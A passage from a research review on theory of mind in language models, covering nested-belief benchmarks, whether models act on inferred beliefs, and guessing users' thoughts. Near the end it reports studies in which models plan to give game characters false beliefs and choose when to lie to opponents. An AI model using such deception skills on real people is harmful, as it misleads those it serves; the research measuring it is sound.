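| Ben leaves and Amy moves the cake to the box alone | the move | seeing it together in the fridge | 2 | fridge |
| The same, but Ben secretly watches through the window | the move | seeing it together in the fridge | 2 | fridge |

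When Ben simply leaves, a solver can still get the right answer by ignoring Amy, because Ben thinks the cake is in the fridge. That shortcut fails when Ben watches through the window, because he then knows the cake is in the box. Full effective order therefore removes some shortcuts but not all, as You et al. acknowledge.

### What the older tests measured

You and colleagues applied this measure to the highest-order questions in three existing tests. In ToMi, a 2019 collection of Sally-Anne-style stories, only 36.2% of the second-order questions had full effective order. In ExploreToM, the program that searches for stories a model gets wrong, 6.6% of the second-order questions did. In Hi-ToM, 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) did. On average, a Hi-ToM question that names four people depends on about two events.

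In Hi-ToM, the most common reason is that an added person saw the same event as the people before them. Another is that people leave at different times but nobody moves the object in between, so the timing doesn't affect the answer. Sometimes one sentence in the story also settles several beliefs at once, for instance when someone makes a public claim.

The test by Street and colleagues has the same problem. Its levels count the reader as well as the characters, and they count mental-state verbs joined by "and", which add no nesting. By this report's definition, the level-six statements are third- or fourth-order. At level six, You and colleagues found an average effective order of 2.00, and no statement above level three had full effective order. A language model annotated the statements for this part of the audit, and many of them concern desires and emotions, which are harder to tie to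 one event than the location of a cake. The exact averages are therefore less certain than those for Hi-ToM, where the researchers could use the program's log of events.

The audit gives more reason to doubt high scores than low ones. GPT-4's score of 93% is poor evidence that it can follow five or six nested mental states, because the statements didn't require that. But GPT-4 still did badly on Hi-ToM in 2023, even though most of that test's questions depend on only one or two events.

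### HopToM

To test longer chains properly, You and colleagues built HopToM. They decided who would see and know what before writing each story, so they could certify that every main question has full effective order. The stories include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and people who are in the room but not paying attention. Each of the 100 sequences of events is written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Each of the 200 texts has one certified question at every order from one to five, for 1,000 in total, plus four control questions that allow some shortcut.

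The table gives the percentage of certified questions answered correctly in September 2026, when the models had to answer directly and without a list of options. The last row comes from a pilot with 20 people.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
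| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People, without rereading | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The models' average falls from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. The small rise at fifth order may come from how the questions are built. The deepest belief in a HopToM question always goes back to one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

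The human scores are even lower, but they don't show that models are better than people at this, because the participants read three stories and answered 27 questions without being able to look back, while the models had the text throughout. The human score of 6.7% at fourth order is 4 correct answers out of 60. The same people scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, where a shortcut was available.

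It is less clear that the missing shortcuts make the questions hard for the leading models. Like people, GPT-6 Sol did better on the fourth-order controls, but by a smaller margin. The other three models did poorly on both kinds of question. They seem to have trouble with long nested questions about complicated stories, whatever the effective order.

When You and colleagues offered seven answer options, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the certified questions about the narratives rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell slightly. You and colleagues point out that options can contain hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but neither explains very well why only one model gained 54 points. Until someone explains the gain, Opus 5.5's low scores in the table are weak evidence that it can't work out who believes what.

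### Reasoning before answering

The 20.0% at fourth order is for models that answer immediately. When You and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, they averaged 39.3% on the fourth-order questions about the narratives. With extended thinking, where a model works through a problem at length before replying, they averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Much of the apparent inability therefore disappears when the models reason before answering, although even with extended thinking they get about two in five of these questions wrong.

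Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that more reasoning can lower accuracy. On Hi-ToM, the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. But moderate step-by-step reasoning helped models that don't normally reason before answering. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, for example, rose from 52.5% to 64.7%.

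Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation causes models to make mistakes on questions about minds, but their limit on reply length is another possible explanation. They capped replies at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. The errors of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of those replies may have been cut off. Accuracy also improved when Gong and colleagues stopped some models early and made them answer, which fits either explanation. The results from You and colleagues are a better guide to current models because they come from newer systems and from questions that need more of the chain.

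### Recording each event once

You et al. also propose HopTrace, a method that splits the work between a model and a short program. The model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record gives where the object was (or where someone said it was), who learned this, and who knew they had learned it. To answer a question, the program builds up the chain one person at a time, searching backwards through the records for the latest one that settles each step.

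For the story in which Ben leaves, the records would be "cake in fridge, seen by Amy and Ben together" and "cake in box, seen by Amy". To find what Amy thinks Ben thinks, the program skips the later record because Ben isn't in it, and answers "fridge".

On the 500 certified questions about the narratives, HopTrace averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 70.3% on fourth-order questions and 81.0% on fifth-order ones, and extended thinking raised these scores to 83.2% and 85.8%. A longer chain requires only another search, which helps explain why accuracy doesn't fall sharply as more people are added.

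RecToM, a rival method from *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), goes through the story again for each person in the question. The model constructs Amy's version of events, then Ben's version from within Amy's, and so on until the only question left is where the object is. Lei, Hu and colleagues report 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. In tests by You and colleagues, an adapted version with other models averaged 72.0% on Hi-ToM and 54.9% on HopToM, and used about 39 times as many tokens as HopTrace. The two Hi-ToM results may not be comparable, because the public release contains every question twice, and for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different official answers.

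HopTrace has an advantage on HopToM because its program follows the same rules that determine the correct answers. When You and colleagues gave it perfect records for 90 questions, it got them all right, which mainly confirms that the program works. With records written by models, it got 73.1%. Hi-ToM is a more independent test because other researchers wrote it. HopTrace averaged 84.9% on Hi-ToM, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step reasoning.

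*Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that tests such as Hi-ToM are difficult mainly because they require complex reasoning, not because they require theory of mind. HopTrace partly supports this, since a program with no understanding of people can do the nested part. But the remaining errors on those 90 questions all come from the records, where the model has to decide who noticed an event and who knew that they had noticed. Those decisions are much closer to what psychologists mean by theory of mind.

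### Where the wrong answers come from

You et al. examined the internals of two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, while they answered directly. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to a shorter version of the question. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a model might instead answer where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is.

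Those percentages alone are weak evidence, because wrong answers can often match a shorter version of the question by chance. Suppose a story mentions six places, one of them the right answer, and the three shorter versions have three different wrong places as their answers. A model that picked among the five wrong places at random would match a shorter version 60% of the time.

Better evidence comes from hiding parts of the story. You et al. blocked the model's attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time, then measured how much less likely its original answer became. When that answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settles the full chain made it about 18 million times less likely in Gemma and 180,000 times less likely in Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter chain cut the answer's probability by less than half.

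The pattern reversed for wrong answers that would have been correct for a shorter question. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while hiding the paragraph for the full chain made almost no difference. The models had answered the shorter question using the evidence for what Amy thinks Ben thinks, rather than guessing.

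You and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, on pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name. Information about the changed name went straight from that name to the position where the model produces its answer. Patching the other names had little effect. If the models worked out Amy's view of Ben at the word "Ben" and then passed it on to "Carol", patching "Carol" should have mattered more. You and colleagues caution that the models may still represent nested beliefs somewhere else. They ran these experiments with thinking turned off, so the results don't show how a model handles a long chain of nested beliefs when it can reason before answering.

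## Do models act on what they infer about others?

A model can correctly state what someone believes and then predict, or do, something that makes no sense given that belief. Most tests so far check only whether the model states the belief correctly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose one's own actions accordingly. The two usually go together in people, so psychologists rarely test them separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody should assume they go together in language models.

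Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move in all 100 rounds. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it chose its own moves almost at random. Riemer and colleagues measure this with regret, the points a player loses by not playing the best possible moves:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points earned) / number of rounds

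A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1. LLaMA-2 70B's regret was 0.97. If it had played the move that beats the move it predicted its opponent would make, its regret would have been 0.05.

The gap may have little to do with theory of mind. After fifty rounds of "rock", predicting another "rock" only requires continuing a pattern, which is what language models learn to do in training. The bad moves don't show a failure to understand the opponent either. When Riemer and colleagues told a later model, LLaMA-3 70B, which move the opponent was about to make, it still played poorly, even though choosing paper when you know that rock is coming takes no theory of mind. Its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that started without knowing the scoring.

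A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason before answering, almost eliminated the problem against a fixed opponent. Its regret was 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's move only 64% of the time when asked. It still did badly at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91. Sohail and colleagues have since found that GPT-5 beats the human average at this game against adaptive programs, so the weakness has probably shrunk.

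### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories, gives a better example of the gap. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? The right answers are that she isn't aware, she will pay, and paying was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

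| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o was right about awareness in 95.6% of the stories and about behaviour in 49.5%. So in at least 46% of the stories, it correctly answered that the person didn't know something but predicted that they would act as if they did. GPT-5 did so in at least 34%.

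One of GPT-4o's explanations shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it gave the same answer. It explained that a neighbour who knew or suspected there was a snake would put safety first, but the story gives the neighbour no reason to suspect one.

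The judgement scores are more surprising, because most are far below chance. GPT-4o consistently called buying mouldy chips unreasonable, whether or not the buyer could have known about the mould. Some very small models scored about 50%, but probably by guessing.

Ambiguity in the questions may explain some of the models' poor performance. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or a good idea given the facts, and buying mouldy chips is reasonable only in the first sense. The behaviour question is also ambiguous, though less so. A storyteller who mentions mould usually means it to matter, and someone who walks to the cashier might be going to complain. But three annotators had to agree on each story and on what an unaware person would do next, and people were more consistent than models across the three questions.

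In the most informative check, Gu and colleagues added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The model could already make the inference and use it, but it often didn't use it without the reminder. GPT-4o also improved a great deal on behaviour, to 82.8%, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Either it had trouble with the further step from belief to blame, or it interpreted "reasonable" in the other sense.

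General advice helped much less. Telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to consider everyone's mental state barely changed their scores. The three models that Gu and colleagues prompted to reason step by step all still scored below 40% on judgement. Models trained to reason generally did better, but o1 scored well below the earlier o1-preview. GPT-5, the newest model in these results, had not closed the gap. It is an open question whether the stronger models released since then have closed it.

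### Predicting actions and explaining them

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether the actions GPT-4o predicts are consistent with the mental states it infers. In their scenario, a character named Jason chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket 50 steps away. They wrote out all 243 combinations of what Jason believes is in each container, which fruit he likes, and what the containers really hold. For each combination, they recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" as his choice.

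Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so a solver that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o didn't always answer "box", and sometimes correctly sent Jason to the basket. In the matching film-festival setting, a full model of beliefs, desires and costs again fitted its answers best, but less closely. The next-best fit was a model that ignores beliefs, which resembles the mistake about Mary.

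Muchovej and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the mental state. Suppose Jason walks to the basket and we know he likes only apples. He must think that the box holds only oranges. More generally, a consistent solver's inferences should follow from its predictions by Bayes' rule:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n is whatever else is known about Jason's mind. Under the rule, a belief becomes more probable the more likely it would have made the action. GPT-4o's inferences didn't match the ones its own predictions implied.

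Muchovej and colleagues also ran a more lenient test that didn't use probabilities. They gave GPT-4o a new story that included the mental state it had inferred, and checked whether it predicted the original action. For example, GPT-4o would contradict itself if it explained Jason's walk by saying that he believes there are apples in the box, but then predicted that someone with that belief would open the box. GPT-4o's explanations and predictions didn't always agree in this test either.

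GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs also carried over between the fruit and film settings better than its inferences about desires, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.18. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated and that it has no theory of mind. The first conclusion is too strong, because predictions and inferences can be fairly closely related without agreeing perfectly. The study also had no human participants, who might contradict themselves on some of these questions too.

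The study tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that answered without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, because language models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns, but they didn't test this prediction on later models. The study is good evidence against GPT-4o having a general model of minds, and the method would be worth repeating on a current system.

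### Partners who know different things

In some games, a player can succeed only by considering what a partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model each choose a word from the same list of four, without communicating. They won if they chose the same word. The best choice is a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players as the one the other is likely to pick. In one scenario, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

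| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is | scalpel | The surgeon has only their own job to go on |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It relates to neither job |

Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others, which were much smaller, did so in only about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's job, most models failed almost completely, and even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

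In the second condition, the model playing the tailor usually made the mistake, choosing "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew who the tailor was. Its written reasoning often misstated or ignored what the surgeon had been told, which points to a failure of inference. In many other games, both players described each other's knowledge correctly and still chose different words, so some of the failures were failures of strategy.

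The third condition is a less convincing test. In another scenario, a carpenter and a pianist choose from "sawdust", "crescendo", "hammer" and "water". The expected word is "water", but "crescendo" stands out at least as much. Rocca and colleagues didn't test human players, so we don't know which word people would choose. There were also only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote them and graded the models' reasoning, which may have favoured Gemini.

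### Hints that a rival can overhear

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which a player must give hints that one person understands and another misunderstands. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered one to four. Each turn, Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a public hint for the keyword behind each digit. Bob and Eve both try to work out the code from the hints, but Eve can't see the keywords. The players then learn the true code, so Eve gradually finds out what each number stands for.

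Lupu and colleagues asked the models playing Alice to predict what Eve would guess. Eve was right on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would be right almost every time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when she had no history to learn from and could only guess among 24 codes. Telling them that Eve did not know the keywords didn't help. The models were treating their own knowledge as Eve's, and poor planning can't explain the mistake because the task at that point was only to predict.

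Two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1, made this mistake, while the older Llama 3.1-70B pointed out that Eve could only guess on the first turn. Llama was less accurate at predicting Eve's exact guess, but models can score better on that measure by making the mistake. A model that always answers with the true code will be right whenever Eve guesses correctly, which is about half of the time.

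Lupu and colleagues also asked models playing Eve to guess the keywords, then separately revealed the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would have thought they were. Most models gave an answer other than the real keywords, which shows that they knew the interceptor couldn't have known them. Under a stricter rule, the answer also had to match Eve's earlier guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time. But the model had no record of that guess, and several guesses may fit the same hints equally well, so failing the stricter test is only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand false beliefs.

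Lupu and colleagues also replayed ten games between human teammates, with models taking over Bob's role. The human Bobs had won 40% of these games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% and GPT-4o won 3%. Two simple programs that choose words by statistical similarity won none, although these programs outperformed the language models when playing with each other. The programs failed with people because they associate words differently than people do, and some of the models' misunderstandings could have the same cause. Shared word associations may also have helped the models in the word-matching games, where every model played with a copy of itself.

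A version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on theory-of-mind stories from ExploreToM did slightly worse than the original at cooperating with people and competing against them.

### Knowing what you don't know

Ackerman's game distinguishes failures of inference from poor play more carefully, and it includes the model's own knowledge. The model is on a team of two in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. It then learns who must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that person answers, the model can ask someone what is in the container, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing loses nothing.

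Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on tasks that involve telling a teammate something, asking, or passing. If the teammate left before the object was moved, the model should tell them. If the teammate already has the right answer in mind, it should pass. If the model has to answer but was out of the room at the end while others stayed inside, it should ask. The ten people did well on every task.

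When they had to act without reasoning first, most older models did little better than chance. Some recent ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging what they knew themselves. In one case, GPT-5 saw an apple go into a box, left the room, and then chose to pass instead of asking its teammate where the apple was. With reasoning turned on, it worked out that someone could have moved the apple, so it asked. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

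Ackerman ran two more experiments on seven of the more capable models, with reasoning turned off. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked six of these models a question about someone's knowledge instead of having them choose an action. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of who knows what | Answering a question about the story |
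|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model itself knows | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether the teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The models played the game well when they had the list, so they understood the rules. Their answers as well as their actions showed that they didn't recognise their own ignorance, which suggests that they hadn't made the inference.

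It is harder to tell whether the third row shows a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The models almost always named the teammate's false belief correctly but often acted wrongly. However, Ackerman scored that question only on stories where the teammate was mistaken, and many of the wrong actions came when the teammate was right. The models tended to give up half a point to tell people things they already believed, which may reflect a habit of being helpful more than a mistake about anyone's mind.

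The scoring raises a doubt about the first row too. A player who asks gets half a point, while one who passes gets a full point if the apple is still in the box. Asking is therefore the better choice only if someone has probably moved the apple, and the story doesn't give the probability of that. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because with the same scoring, six of the seven models made the expected choice every time when the list included a reminder that things can happen while they are out of the room. The models also did poorly when Ackerman simply asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container.

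Reasoning also made the models better at choosing when to lie to opponents, which the rules allow. They lied more often when the opponent would otherwise have answered correctly, and more often saved the half point by not lying when the opponent was already mistaken.

### Causing someone to believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne task. They told a model what a character should end up believing, and the model had to bring that belief about by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket, the model could let her see it there, send her out, and then move it. A task could have up to three such goals, and some goals were second-order beliefs.

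GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on the false-belief tasks. The comparison with people isn't exact, because they used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, which probably raised the human score. People's performance varied less than GPT-5's when the setting of the same task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding.

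To separate planning from inference, Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a finished story with questions about who believed what. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions about the story. If it passed 80% of the story versions, it would pass only about 33% of the versions where it had to act. Since it could follow the same kinds of belief in a story, much of its difficulty must have been in planning, where one wrong move can undo an earlier success. GPT-5 did about equally well at stating beliefs and acting on them in this task.

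All the models were better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. But people showed the same pattern, and the difficulty of deception may explain the models' results more simply than a reluctance to deceive would. To give someone a false belief, a planner has to control both what that person sees and what they don't.

The characters were also unusually easy to manipulate, because they went wherever the model sent them, noticed everything in the room and never wondered why they had been asked to leave. A model could succeed by carefully tracking who was present for each event. With real people, it would also have to anticipate what they might overlook, doubt or work out for themselves.

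## Can a model guess what its own user is thinking?

People usually send chatbots short messages. In ThoughtTrace, the collection of conversations and private notes that Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, the median user message was 13 tokens long, or about ten words. A model responding to such a message has to infer why the user sent it and what they thought of the previous reply. Researchers can check those inferences against what users reported in their notes.

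The 1,058 participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website for research. They spent up to ten minutes on each of two tasks, without knowing which model they were talking to. This produced 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes on reasons and reactions. The model had no access to the notes.

Three leading models of the time then read the conversations and guessed the content of each note in one sentence. For a reason, the model saw everything up to and including the user's message. For a reaction, it also saw the user's next message, if there was one, because that is often the best clue. Another model scored each guess from 1 (no meaningful overlap with the note) to 5 (the same meaning). A score of 2 means a vague or incidental connection, and 3 means the guess captures part of the note but misses its core. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

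The table also includes a second test, in which the models predicted the user's next message with and without the notes.

| | Guessing reasons (1–5) | Guessing reactions (1–5) | Next message, without notes (0–100) | Next message, with notes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
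| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

### Two wrong guesses

In one conversation, a user gave their height and weight and asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant sent exercise tables for each day and added a section on cardio, a sample week, a list of tips, and nutrition advice with a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories. The user then asked for a five-day, 2,200-calorie diet without lactose or eggs.

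Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed that the user was satisfied with the workout plan and the calorie target, but needed meals without dairy or eggs. But the user had written "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition" and added that they only wanted the three-day plan. The guess scored 1 out of 5.

Jin and colleagues say that Gemini missed the user's frustration. But the user then asked for a diet, using a calorie figure from the advice they privately objected to. Most human readers would probably have made the same guess.

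GPT-5.4 made a mistake that looks easier to avoid. A user wanted a quick meal before going to the gym. The assistant suggested one with microwaveable rice and offered to adapt it for someone without a microwave. The user replied that they didn't have a microwave and asked for other suggestions. GPT-5.4 guessed that they were partly disappointed, but the note contained only praise for the answer's detail. The user's reply was weak evidence of a complaint because they were accepting the assistant's offer.

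### What a score of 2.93 means

These averages are hard to interpret because nobody knows what a good guesser would score. Suppose three reasons fit a message equally well, and the judge gives 5 for the right one and 2 for either of the others. A guesser who understood the situation perfectly would still average only 3.

Some notes would also be hard for anyone to match, such as "trying to conclude" and "to develop previous message", which Jin and colleagues list among their examples of reasons. In the next-message test, they used only notes that a model had rated as informative, but they describe no such filter for the guessing test.

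A guess about the user's reason that simply restated their message might have scored about as well as the models' guesses did. In the same study, GPT-5.4 rated how well each message expressed the reason behind it, also from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.22. The comparison is rough because the two scales are worded differently and the judges weren't always the same. For reactions, the user's next message scored 2.00, so the models' score of 2.54 suggests that they added something.

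That addition may be minor, because 72.2% of the reactions were plain approval. Someone who always guessed that the user was happy would usually be right about their general attitude. Jin and colleagues don't report how that guess would score. Their prompt also told the models to say where and why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied, which may have encouraged them to invent complaints like the one about the microwave.

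The models did not all have the same judge, which complicates comparisons between them. To prevent models from favouring their own answers, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark the guesses by Gemini and Opus, and had either Gemini or Opus mark each guess by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored lower because its judges were stricter. Gemini's lead over Opus on reactions is more reliable, since GPT-5.4 judged both. Jin and colleagues do not describe checking these marks against human ones.

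If having to write notes made users' thoughts tidier, thoughts in ordinary conversations would be even harder to guess than the ones in ThoughtTrace.

### How well people guess each other's thoughts

Jin and colleagues didn't ask people to guess the same notes, so we can't tell whether the models did badly or the task is too hard for anyone. The closest human comparison comes from a method that the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues published in 1990.

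Two people have a conversation on camera. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each watches the recording again, stopping where the other person did, and guesses what the other person wrote. Human judges compare each guess with what was written and give it 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. A person's empathic accuracy is their total points as a percentage of the maximum.

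Ickes told Bye (2011) in an interview that strangers average about 20% accuracy when guessing each other's thoughts, and close friends about 30%. Married couples do about as well as close friends or slightly better, and the upper limit seems to be around 60%. But in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged only 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts.

A language model is in a similar position to someone reading a transcript. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) asked 197 students to guess what speakers were thinking or feeling in 16 short excerpts from conversations between two people debating which recent films were the most influential. Some students watched the video with sound, while others had only the audio, the transcript or the silent video. In one excerpt, the speaker had written "BORED!" to describe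 their own state. Students got one point for guessing that the speaker was calm and just listening, and two for guessing bored and uncomfortable.

The table shows the results for students who had to infer both thoughts and feelings.

| What the students had | Average points out of 32 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 9.06 | 28% |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28% |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 19% |
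| Silent video | 4.15 | 13% |
| Guesses matched to the wrong excerpts | 1.89 | 6% |

For the last row, Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the guesses of 17 students and rescored them to see how many points a guess could earn by luck. The same check would be useful for ThoughtTrace, because so many users wrote approving notes that a guess about one user's reaction would often fit another's.

On a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 1 to 5, the models' average for reasons would be 48, compared with 19% for the transcript readers. That doesn't mean the models are better than people, because in ThoughtTrace a guess only vaguely connected to the note gets 2 out of 5, whereas Ickes's judges would probably give it nothing. The students also saw only about half a minute of conversation at a time. Still, their results show that people often guess wrong even when they can see and hear the other person.

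One reason is that people don't say everything they think. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) use "transparency" to mean how closely someone's words match their thoughts. Someone may hold back out of politeness, for example, or think about dinner while talking about something else. In their experiment, 326 American students watched filmed interviews with men from the Middle East and guessed what the men were thinking. Students were more accurate when their guesses stayed close to what the man was saying, and also when they relied more on stereotypes about Middle Eastern men. Hodges and Kezer had expected the stereotypes to mislead the students.

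A language model can use both strategies, since it has the user's words and has learned many generalisations about people. Neither helps much with a user who privately dislikes an answer that most people would appreciate. Friends guess each other's thoughts better than strangers do, which suggests that models might do better if they could consult a user's earlier conversations, but the models in ThoughtTrace had only the current one.

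### Models and people judging the same emotions

*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) reported no known use of this kind of test in research on language processing. Oded, Rubin and colleagues have since tried something close to it in *Reading between the lines* (2026), giving transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The models judged the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, who either read the transcripts or watched the videos.

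Guessing how someone feels is easier than guessing what they are thinking. Hodges and Kezer give the example of a woman at a bar who feels good. She may be glad that a hard day's work is over, or that someone is flirting with her.

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions or "neutral". Other people and five models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. Their labels were scored against the author's using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a labeller finds more of the author's emotions and names fewer wrong ones. The models scored 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and people who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28.

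The models and the more similar group of people were equally precise, with about 38% of the emotions they named matching the author's. But the models found 50% of the author's emotions, while people found 29%. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues combined labels by majority vote, so an emotion that only one of three people noticed didn't count.

Models score much higher on tests with a fixed answer key. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. A high score on these tests shows agreement with the key, whereas the people who wrote the social media posts could say what they had felt.

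Models judged emotions at least as well as human readers given the same material, so people might not beat them on ThoughtTrace either. Nobody has tested this directly, and nobody seems to have repeated the guessing test with the stronger models released since.

### What changes when a model knows the thoughts

A model may guess wrong because it reasons poorly or because it lacks information. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests this by asking GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to detect hidden disagreements in conversations. Their F1 scores rose by more than 20 percentage points when they also received the participants' inner thoughts or other private context. With this information, Qwen3-8B did better than any model that had only the conversation.

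The paper attributes the gap to missing information and proposes training models to infer each participant's perspective from the conversation. But the experiment can't show how much of that perspective a reader could infer, because telling a model what people think would help whether or not the conversation contained enough clues.

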